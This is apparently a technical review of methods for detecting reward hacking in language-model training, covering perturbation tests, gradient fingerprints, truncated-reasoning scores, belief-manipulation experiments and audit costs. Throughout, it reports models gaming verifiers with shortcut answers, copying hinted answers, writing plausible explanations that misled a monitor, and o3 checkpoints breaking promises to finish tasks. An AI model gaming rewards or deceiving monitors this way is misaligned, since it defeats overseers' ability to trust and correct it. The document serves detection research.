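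On flattery, the auditor missed 8.6% of exploits and wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses. EST missed 88.3% of flattering responses in its own test, but the two miss rates aren't directly comparable because the auditor had trained on flattery and the tests used different data. The auditor's error rates on flattery, padding and cheating on coding tests would imply an average AUROC of at least 0.88, but the paper reports 0.82 elsewhere. The two figures probably come from different sets of responses, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

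An auditor trained on flattery detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on coding tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. The method needs a frozen reward model whose internals the developer can read, which rules out a judge available only through another company's interface. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss faults that come from the preference data. If human raters liked being flattered, the auditor could classify flattery as genuine.

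Gradient fingerprints require access to the model being trained rather than to the judge. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. They compress the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint, and sort the fingerprints into two groups. An expert (a strong language model in the experiments) inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the gaming.

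The method targets reasoning that looks plausible but depends on a shortcut. In the tests, some maths and coding prompts contained hidden hints, and a set of multiple-choice logic questions allowed lucky guesses. The method's F1 was around 80% on logic and code, compared with about 60% for a method that cuts the reasoning short. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code. On maths, the fingerprints worked less well once more than 90% of responses were gamed, because the sorting tends to form groups of similar size. The expert doesn't need to know the loophole beforehand, which is an advantage over perturbation. Wang and colleagues did not test flattery or invented citations.

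Naboulsi's study suggests that a general lie detector would not be enough to catch invented citations. A simple classifier trained on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947. On the model's own citations, its AUROC was 0.434, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier, trained on real and invented citations, reached 0.886 on citations from new questions. The internal states contained a usable signal, but finding it took labelled examples of that particular exploit.

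## Perturbing the task or the reasoning instead of the wording

An evaluator can also test a response by perturbing the task or the model's reasoning instead of rewriting the response. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing keeps the answer fixed and renames the objects in the task that the verifier checks it against. TRACE cuts the model's reasoning short and makes the model answer early. Both methods compare scores before and after a controlled change, but neither assumes that good work keeps its score when its format changes. The renaming test assumes that a genuine rule still works when the objects have new names, which follows from logic. TRACE relies on the empirical assumption, often false, that a model needs most of its reasoning to succeed honestly.

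### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a short rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is

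`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the colour of C is red. But a model can also just repeat the labels:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The instructions were to find a pattern, but the list states none and can't be used to predict a third train's direction. A verifier that only checks whether the answer gives each listed train the right direction will still accept it. Researchers often use such verifiers because the same rule can be written in many ways, such as with a different order of conditions or different variable names. Comparing answers with one reference rule would reject many good ones.

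Isomorphic Perturbation Testing runs the verifier twice on the same answer, first with the original puzzle and then with a copy in which a program has renamed train0 and train1 to t1 and t2, and their cars to c1 and c2. The colours stay the same, so the rule about red cars still sorts the trains correctly, but the list fails because the new puzzle has no train0. Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

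### Why a genuine rule must pass

Write B for the facts about the trains, H for the model's answer and e for a conclusion such as "train0 is eastbound". Let Φ be a renaming that gives every train and car a new name of its own. What follows from a set of statements doesn't depend on what the objects are called, so

B and H imply e exactly when Φ(B) and Φ(H) imply Φ(e).

Renaming does not change a rule that mentions no particular train or car, so Φ(H) = H. The rule gives each renamed train the same direction as before, so if it passed the original check, it also passes the new one.

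EST has no such guarantee, because the value of a layout depends on its readers. Testing whether a rule about red cars still holds after the names are changed doesn't require a survey of readers. It also doesn't require a language model to rewrite the text, so it avoids the unintended improvements that distort format sensitivity.

A person still has to decide which words are mere names. Helff and colleagues rename trains and cars but keep words such as "red" and "short". If the real pattern in a puzzle were that trains stopping at Geneva go east, renaming the stations would make the test reject a correct answer.

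Passing both checks doesn't prove that a rule is good. A model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one's features instead of naming it. Its rule might say that a train is eastbound if it has a short red car, or a long blue car and a green one, and so on, with one clause for each train. This list survives the renaming because it contains no names, and Helff and colleagues count every answer that passes the renamed check as genuine. Testing the rule on trains that the model had not seen would expose many such lists.

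### Which models took shortcuts

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. In the table, "solved" means the answer passed the renamed check. The last column also counts the shortcuts, which gives the score under the weaker verifier.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved | Hardest puzzles accepted by the weaker verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
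| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5 chat | 0 | 14% | 14% |

The weaker verifier would have ranked GPT-5-nano first on the hardest puzzles, although the model solved only 3% of them. GPT-5-nano also produced about three quarters of the shortcuts in the study.

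According to Helff and colleagues, eight of the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, had no training with verifiable rewards. None of the eight took shortcuts, though shortcuts could have helped, since even the best of them solved only 14% of the hardest puzzles. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper's account of how OpenAI trained its models is only an assumption. Two models that were trained with verifiable rewards, Olmo-3 7B and 32B, took no shortcuts. Between 39% and 53% of the Ministral models' answers were not valid logic, so those answers could not have passed either check. The models also differ greatly in how much they reason. GPT-4o used about 300 tokens (word fragments) per puzzle, while GPT-5-mini at high effort used about 13,000. At low effort,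 GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts either.

The Olmo models offer a closer comparison because Olmo-3.1 32B had the same training set-up as Olmo-3 32B, but more training. Shortcuts rose from none in Olmo-3 32B to 13 in 1,000 in Olmo-3.1 32B. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though shortcuts were still rare.

Reasoning effort had a much larger effect. As GPT-5-mini's effort setting rose from low to medium to high, its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 (the paper's table adds up to 83). It also solved more puzzles without shortcuts. But among the hardest puzzles that it failed to solve, the share it answered with a shortcut rose from zero to about 9% to 42%.

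Some of the shortcuts looked like rules. For one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, and then named the cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training pressure has taught models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the model phrased its list as a rule because the prompt required one. The renaming test catches such a list as easily as a plain one because the test doesn't depend on the form of the answer.

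### Training with the stricter verifier

Comparisons between finished models can't show what caused the shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the verifier that used the original names, and the other from the verifier that used new names. The researchers tracked both scores, each out of 10, in both runs.

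With the weaker verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the score with the original names kept rising while the score with new names levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the weaker check taught the model to list trains. The experiment used one run for each verifier and one size of model, so it is weaker evidence of how large the gap would usually be.

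The experiment also suggests using perturbation to set training rewards, as well as to detect gaming. A developer who penalises responses flagged by EST will sometimes penalise a useful table, but a reward based on renamed puzzles can't penalise a genuine rule. Longer training against the stricter verifier could still lead a model to produce lists of features, which that verifier accepts.

### Where renaming works

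Few tasks allow a test like this, because the answer must be general enough to apply after the change, and a program must be able to compute the new correct result. Code often meets both conditions. If a model writes a function to sort numbers, an evaluator can run it on new numbers, and a function that only returns the expected outputs of the original tests will fail.

Researchers can also prove mathematically that a change is harmless when they are testing the verifier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses metamorphic testing, which checks how a system responds to changes with a known effect, on programs that grade maths answers. If a verifier rejects an answer that is correct by construction, no person or stronger model is needed to confirm the mistake. This is the opposite fault from gaming, because the verifier penalises a model for good work.

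This guarantee doesn't hold for advice or summaries. If an evaluator renames the people in a news article, every existing summary becomes wrong, including the honest ones. Renaming them in the summaries too would leave honest and padded summaries equally intact.

Even in mathematics, a final answer may not show how the model found it. Suppose a model is asked how many triangles with three different side lengths can be formed from the corners of a cube. The answer is 24, and it stays 24 when the corners are renamed, whether the model worked it out or copied it from somewhere. An evaluator has to test the reasoning to tell which the model did.

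### How TRACE cuts the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built training data that let models copy the answers to maths problems. They put the correct answer in front of each problem, where it looked like a problem number, so a question about a cube, with the answer 24, became number 24. In one response to that question, the model reached a wrong result, appeared to correct itself and finished with 24. The response looked like ordinary problem-solving, but the model could already give 24 if the researchers made it answer near the start of its reasoning.

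TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) turns this observation into a score. It has no connection with the collection of coding transcripts, also called TRACE, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). The method works as follows:

1. Take a finished response and cut off its reasoning at several points, from near the start to the end.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
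3. Score the forced answers. In maths, the researchers sampled five at each cut and took the share that earned the reward. In code, they sampled one and took the share of tests that it passed.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The TRACE score is the area under this curve.

Suppose an evaluator cuts two responses at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their reasoning. In an honest response, the forced answers earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. In a copied one, they earn 0.8 and then 1 at every later cut. If straight lines join the points, the areas are

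honest: 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2) = 0.275

copied: 0.25 × (0.8/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.975.

In TRACE, unlike EST, the suspicious response is the one whose score doesn't drop, even when most of its reasoning has gone.

The reward in step 3 comes from the same verifier the model trained against, with any flaws it has. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Their early answers were also negative, so those answers earned full reward from the start despite being wrong, and the TRACE score was high.

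### The threshold and the results

An evaluator also has to decide how high a TRACE score must be to count as suspicious. The ideal comparison would be a model trained on the same problems without the loophole, but a developer who hasn't found the loophole can't remove it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore use the model's average score before reinforcement learning. They reason that this score reflects normal effort on the easiest problems, so a trained model that needs even less reasoning on harder problems is probably cheating.

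The threshold has two weaknesses. If the initial model already copies from hints, its average will be high, which makes later copying harder to detect. Honest responses also vary, so some will exceed the average.

To label responses, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as gamed if the model succeeded with the correct hint and failed with the wrong one. Swapping the hint also perturbs the task, and more directly than TRACE does, but an evaluator can do it only after finding the hint.

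In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on data in which every problem had a hint. The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. In maths, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE held at about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The coding prompt included an instruction to disclose any use of the provided solution, but the model instead wrote plausible explanations for the copied code, which misled the monitor.

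The maths result is impressive, but the code result is hard to assess without knowing what share of the responses were gamed. If at least 43% were, flagging every response would have given an F1 of at least 0.6.

The researchers gave the same prompts, hints included, to a model that had trained without loopholes, and it needed nearly all of its reasoning to earn the reward. This is good evidence against the idea that any model would copy a number printed in its prompt if it had no time to think. TRACE also worked when only part of the training data had a loophole, and its F1 quickly rose above 0.8.

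The claim that TRACE can discover unknown loopholes has much weaker support. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers, but the prompt had nearly revealed this already by saying that cheating cases "typically have hints at the beginning".

TRACE may also be poor at detecting cheating early in training. In later work on gradient fingerprints, Wang, Pham and colleagues, one of whom also led the TRACE study, found that TRACE's F1 on the disguised maths hints was at most 53% in the early steps of training. The original study reported better results, but it started measuring only once the cheating model was earning more reward than a clean one, when cheating was easier to spot.

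The fingerprint researchers also used TRACE to choose which correct-looking responses to keep for further training. Compared with choosing at random, this led to higher true accuracy in maths (35.0% vs 32.0%) and on multiple-choice logic questions (50.4% vs 48.3%), but not in code (15.4% vs 15.9%). Choosing by fingerprint led to higher accuracy than either method on all three, at 37.1%, 53.5% and 23.3%.

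### Does cheating take less effort?

TRACE relies on the idea that a model cheats because cheating is easier. That is often true, but a high TRACE score can have other causes. Suppose forced answers fail until the model has written k words of its reasoning and pass from then on. If the full reasoning has L words, the area under the curve is

TRACE score = 1 − k / L.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses essentially this k, the shortest reasoning that is enough for a correct answer, to define a problem's difficulty for a particular model. So when the answer is honest, TRACE measures how easy the problem was relative to how much the model wrote.

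An honest model that needs 300 words to solve a problem but writes 400 scores 0.25. If training teaches it to solve the problem with only 100 words but it still writes 400, its score rises to 0.75. The score also rises to 0.75 if it still needs 300 words but writes 1,200. Neither model has cheated, and the first has improved, but both could exceed a threshold taken from the initial model.

Research on honest reasoning suggests that these are ordinary cases. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer early on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers were accurate almost from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also trained a small classifier to read the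 model's answer from its internal states. For 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier was at least 90% confident from the first step to the end.

In the same study, the classifier could identify the answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it. The larger model can probably produce more of the answers without reasoning. As models improve, TRACE will therefore misclassify more of their honest responses as cheating.

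Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answers on four kinds of task and found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the reasoning on only 32% of queries. After its last change of answer, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. This shows that settling on an answer early is normal. It doesn't mean that TRACE would wrongly flag the 68% of queries where the answer never changed, because many of those early answers may have been incorrect and earned no reward.

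Wang, Joshi and colleagues anticipate much of this. They say that TRACE suits tasks where the model has to reason to reach the answer, and that multiple-choice questions and some puzzles let it guess. They also suggest correcting for unnecessary reasoning by comparing the trained and initial models on clean questions, but they have not yet tried this. The clean questions would need to be as hard as the suspicious ones. In their experiments, which used small models and difficult problems, the score of honestly trained models stayed flat or fell, so the problem did not arise.

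For more complex loopholes, they propose letting the model wrap up its reasoning briefly instead of answering at once. This calls for caution, because a capable model could also wrap up an honest solution quickly. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) let models continue freely from each step of a maths solution and measured how often they reached the correct answer. In some responses, the model was more likely than not to succeed from every step, including the first. The share of these responses rose from 24% to 61% when a small Qwen3 model used its thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% without thinking as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. However, free continuation gives a model much more room than a brief summary would.

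TRACE can also miss cheating that takes effort. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts on the train puzzles when it reasoned for longer, and Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models list the trains only after failing to find a rule. If such a model had to answer early, it might offer one of its failed rules, earn no reward and get a low TRACE score. Testing this would require access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-5.

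Cheating that takes more effort may be easier to catch by reading the model's reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised some hints as calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to use these hints but ended up with almost the same reward as with plain ones. The monitor caught these cases more often because the models had to write out the calculation. Using a monitor alongside TRACE would therefore catch some of the cheating that TRACE misses.

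Penalising high TRACE scores during training could create a new form of reward gaming. The researchers expect that models would learn to hold back the copied answer until the reasoning was complete, though they have not tested this.

### A version that needs no reward

TRACE needs a verifier to score the forced answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, instead compare them with the model's own final answer. At each cut, they sample five forced answers and calculate the share that match the final one. The latency is the earliest point in the reasoning at which this share reaches 0.8. A low latency means the model settled on its answer almost immediately.

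One experiment tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 50 grade-school maths problems, once normally and once with a hint that stated the answer. Median latency fell from 73% of the reasoning without the hint to 3% with it. Latency separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878, and it was higher without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. In the 40 pairs where both answers were correct, the AUROC was 0.931, so the method was not just detecting errors.

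The experiment shows that latency can detect a hint in the prompt, but not that it can detect gaming. Nobody had trained the model to cheat, and the labels record whether a hint was present, not whether the model used it. The hint also stayed in the prompt when the model had to answer early, so a model that had ignored it and solved the problem properly might still have repeated it then. Some easy problems produced low latency with or without the hint, as expected from TRACE's problem with easy tasks.

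Dropping the reward also loses information. With the earlier verifier that accepts any negative number, a model might give −3, −8 and −15 at successive cuts and end with −22. Every answer earns the reward, so TRACE flags the response. But none of the early answers matches the final one, so self-commitment latency is high and the response looks honest. Self-commitment latency therefore fits cases where the model copies one particular answer, and a developer who has the verifier should usually prefer TRACE.

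### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, vary what the model believes its grader rewards. In this joint project of OpenAI and the research group Apollo, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's say the reverse. A model that seeks reward will behave differently in the two cases. The researchers instil the belief through training because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognise it as a test. They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time when it believed that the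 grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. When the researchers tested models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership, the method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users often sided with the grader. Unlike EST, the renaming test and TRACE, this measure describes a model's motives and can't show whether a particular response earned its score. A reward-seeking model with an accurate grader may give excellent answers, and a model can exploit a bad grader out of habit without holding any belief about it.

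## What the extra scoring costs

A judge normally scores each response once. Auditing one response with the Evaluator Stress Test (EST) also requires ten rewrites, ten validity checks and ten more scores from the judge. Akter and colleagues still report that their detection system adds only 2.1% to training time. The figure is low because they audit only a sample of responses at each checkpoint.

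### A formula for the overhead

Suppose a developer audits n responses at a time and perturbs each one K times. Each copy takes time w to write, v to check and s to score. If T is the training time between audits, then

overhead = n × K × (w + v + s) / T.

This formula assumes that training stops during the audit and that the judge has already scored the originals. Scoring each original m more times adds n × m × s to the numerator. If the audit runs on separate machines, training can continue, and the overhead is money rather than time. Replacing the times in the numerator with prices gives the cost.

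Some rewrites also fail the validity check. At the pass rates Akter and colleagues report, a developer who replaces the failures needs about 10.8 rewrites to get ten usable ones. *SP^2DPO* (2026) similarly allows for retries in its formula for the cost of judge-based benchmarks, and warns that this cost can dominate an experimental budget.

### Where the 2.1% comes from

According to Akter and colleagues, running all ten perturbations takes about 0.8 seconds per response, and the correlation tracker adds 0.1 seconds per checkpoint. They don't report how many responses they check in each audit. An audit of 500 responses would take 400 seconds, which is 2.1% of training time only if audits are about 5.3 hours of training apart. It would add 11% if it ran after every hour of training, and 33% if it ran after every 20 minutes.

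Each of Helff and colleagues' training runs took about 500 steps and 48 hours on 64 H100 graphics processors, or roughly 346 seconds per step. Auditing 500 responses every 50 steps would have added 2.3%. If training had stopped for the audits, each one would have left the processors idle for a total of about seven processor-hours.

The 0.8 seconds is probably an average over many responses processed at once. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that hosted judges took a median of 0.55 seconds (GPT-4.1 mini) and 1.89 seconds (GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort) to return a single short verdict. EST has to write each copy before the judge can score it, so one response alone would usually take longer than 0.8 seconds. Akter and colleagues name neither the rewriting model nor the hardware, so other developers can't tell whether they would match this speed.

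The 2.1% figure is also less exact than it looks. Akter and colleagues report an overhead of 2.1% for the detector alone, but only 1.8% for training with judge randomisation, which the detector triggers. They also report 2.4% for data filtering alone, but 2.1% for all three interventions together.

### Auditing every response

If each step of a run like Helff's used 1,000 responses, auditing them all at 0.8 seconds each would add 800 seconds to a 346-second step. This 231% overhead would lengthen the 48-hour run to about 159 hours.

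If the judge's scoring takes up a share f of training time and the developer audits a share p of the responses, the extra scorings increase training time by a fraction 10 × p × f. When scoring takes 20% of training time, auditing 1% of responses adds 2%, and auditing all of them adds 200%. Rewriting the responses takes additional time.

Each scoring takes longer with a large reasoning model. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) reports that its fastest judge took about 1.5 seconds per request and its slowest about 90 seconds. An audit of 500 responses needs 5,000 extra scorings. With 50 requests running at once, these would take about three minutes at GPT-6 Astra's median speed, but two and a half hours at 90 seconds each, which is nearly half of the 5.3 hours between audits.

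Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or 0.12 cents per rewrite. At that rate, ten rewrites of similar length would cost 1.2 cents. The table adds the estimated cost of ten scorings, based on the fees Li and colleagues measured. JEV, the cheapest judge they tested, is a commercial service that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text.

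| Judge | Fee per 1,000 scorings | One audited response | Ten audits of 500 responses | All 500,000 responses in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 13.4 cents | $669 | $66,900 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 1.6 cents | $80 | $7,950 |
| JEV | $0.044 | 1.2 cents | $62 | $6,220 |

Scoring makes up 91% of the cost with GPT-6 Astra, but rewriting makes up 75% with GPT-4.1 mini, so a developer who wants to save money should first work out which step costs more.

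These fees are for short verdicts without an explanation. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates 1.4 cents for one GPT-4.1 judgment with about 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, which is about seven times what Li and colleagues paid per judgment for the same model. Rescoring a long answer against a detailed list of criteria could therefore cost several times the amounts in the table.

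Controls also multiply the number of calls. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), one judge had to give 2,400 verdicts to compare four models' summaries of 200 articles in both orders. Repeating this with four judges, two prompt layouts and six evaluation procedures brought the total to about 128,000 calls. Most of the running time was spent waiting for the hosted models to reply.

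### Human time

EST also requires human work. Akter and colleagues call for 100 human-labelled samples during the first five checkpoints, and for recalibration every 20 checkpoints or whenever the type of response changes markedly. People also spot-check some of the rewrites at 4.2% of checkpoints, which takes about 25 minutes per ten-checkpoint run.

The 25 minutes is an average over all runs, most of which need no spot check. Each check therefore takes about an hour, or 71 seconds for each of its 50 samples. At the same pace, one person would need two hours to label 100 calibration samples, and having three people each label all of them would take six hours of work in total. The real time is probably longer, because deciding whether a response games the judge is harder than deciding whether two texts mean the same thing.

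A hundred labels is also a small sample for setting a threshold. If 17% of responses are gamed, it contains about 17 gamed ones, and a recall estimate based on them has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

Two further tasks could take far longer than the 25 minutes. Akter and colleagues' rule for checking summaries, as written, would apply at almost every checkpoint and take about ten hours per run. The correlation tracker needs new human scores too, and collecting 50 at each of ten checkpoints would take roughly another ten hours.

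Recalibration matters because old labels can stop being valid. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that sorts records of AI coding sessions into categories. The researchers had two judges relabel 500 sessions. Where the judges agreed, their label matched the stored one, which a model had written, only 26.9% of the time. The researchers attribute the mismatch to changes in the models, prompts and categories. A change of model or prompt could also make a gaming threshold out of date.

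### What the other methods cost

The table compares EST with RATE's double rewriting, TRACE's forced early answers and Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which renames the objects in a puzzle.

| Method | Extra writing per response | Extra scoring per response | Reported cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EST | 10 rewrites | 10 by the judge, plus 10 validity checks | about 0.8 seconds |
| RATE | 2 rewrites | 2 by the reward model | 0.24 cents, for rewriting only |
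| TRACE, maths | 5 short answers per cut | 5 checks per cut | none |
| TRACE, code | 1 program per cut | 1 run of the tests per cut | none |
| Isomorphic Perturbation Testing | none | 1 more check by a program | none |

RATE's price is for testing one attribute, so testing length, lists and headers separately would triple it. The price is also based on OpenAI's batch rate, a discount for jobs that can wait, which wouldn't suit an audit that has to finish before training can continue. RATE costs little per response, but it has to average over many responses, which partly offsets the saving.

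Wang, Joshi and colleagues don't say how many cuts TRACE makes. With ten cuts, a maths response would need 50 forced answers. These could still take less computation than ten rewrites, because each answer may be only a few tokens long and the software running the model can reuse its work on the reasoning before the cut. If each answer took ten tokens, the model would write 500 tokens, compared with 3,000 for ten rewrites of a 300-token response. In code, each forced answer is a whole program, so the saving is smaller. TRACE needs no separate judge or rewriting model, though its developers still call for ways to measure reasoning effort with less computation.

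Isomorphic Perturbation Testing is by far the cheapest method. Helff and colleagues paid about $103 for GPT-5's answers to 1,000 puzzles, and the renamed check required no further calls to the model. In training, this check can replace the original one, so the developer can apply it to every response at almost no extra cost.

### Ways to spend less

Using a smaller model for the rewrites would save money. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports 2,150 calls to Llama-3-8B for $0.04, at about 460 tokens per call. At that price, ten rewrites would cost about 0.02 cents instead of 1.2. This would cut most of the total cost with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, but only about 9% with GPT-6 Astra. A weaker model is also likely to change more than it should, which would cause more false positives.

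Some format perturbations don't require a language model. A short program can remove header marks, bold type and bullet symbols without changing the words. This uses almost no compute and avoids the side effects of having a model rewrite the text, such as corrected spelling. However, the program can't turn a list into flowing prose, because that requires new connecting words.

An audit that makes only two copies of each kind and scores the original one extra time needs four rewrites and five extra scorings, instead of ten of each. If the judge's repeat noise is 0.5 points, the standard error of each sensitivity falls slightly, from 0.55 to 0.50, but that of the difference between format and content sensitivity rises from 0.32 to 0.50. For a reward model with no repeat noise, fewer copies make all these estimates less precise.

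A developer who only wants the average for a checkpoint can spread the copies over more responses. Making one format and one content perturbation for each of 2,500 responses takes 5,000 rewrites, the same as making ten perturbations for each of 500. The average will usually be more precise with more responses, because responses tend to differ more from one another than copies of the same response do, but the verdicts on individual responses will be much noisier.

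Another option is to audit only high-scoring responses, since gaming raises scores. Auditing the top fifth cuts the extra scoring by 80%. The judge must then score those originals again, because some will have reached the top by luck. The audit will also miss a bad response that gaming has lifted only to an average score. The share of top responses flagged doesn't show how common gaming is overall, so EST's 10% limit for intervening would no longer apply. Adding a small random sample would help with the last two problems.

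A first filter that needs little compute can select which responses get a full audit. Akter and colleagues used one for games and simulated robots, skipping the compute-heavy detectors for episodes with a confident early classification. This cut the overhead from 8.3% to 4.2%, but they don't report how much gaming the filter missed. For text, the simplest filter is to skip responses that have no formatting, since removing formatting can't change them. Filtering on the amount of formatting is riskier. In Akter and colleagues' study, a detector based on bullets and headers caught only 57.2% of gamed responses, so filtering with it at the same setting would exclude more than two fifths of them from EST.

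A cheap judge could also serve as the filter. Li and colleagues used JEV's verdict when JEV was confident and GPT-6 Astra's otherwise. On 1,610 pairs of responses, this combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of tasks, the combination only matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, and it cost just a quarter less because it used GPT-6 Astra for 74% of pairs.

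The cheap judge can't do the rescoring in EST, because that would measure its own sensitivity to format instead of the training judge's. It could still flag responses that the training judge scores much higher than it does, but cheap judges may be weakest on the responses they would need to flag. JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% when both answers had the same style to 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborately written, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. JEV's confidence also predicted its mistakes less well on the elaborate answers, so a filter based on it could miss heavily formatted responses that the training judge overrates.

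Developers with many audited responses could train a small model to predict EST's verdicts and run it on every response. Weng and colleagues did something similar for their sorting task. Their small judge cost about $0.06 per 1,000 sessions, compared with $6.30 for the large model that produced its training labels. Its answers matched those labels 83% to 92.5% of the time on two yes-or-no questions, but less than 70% of the time when choosing among eight categories. A small model trained on EST's verdicts would also learn EST's mistakes, and it might miss a format that the language model started using later in training.
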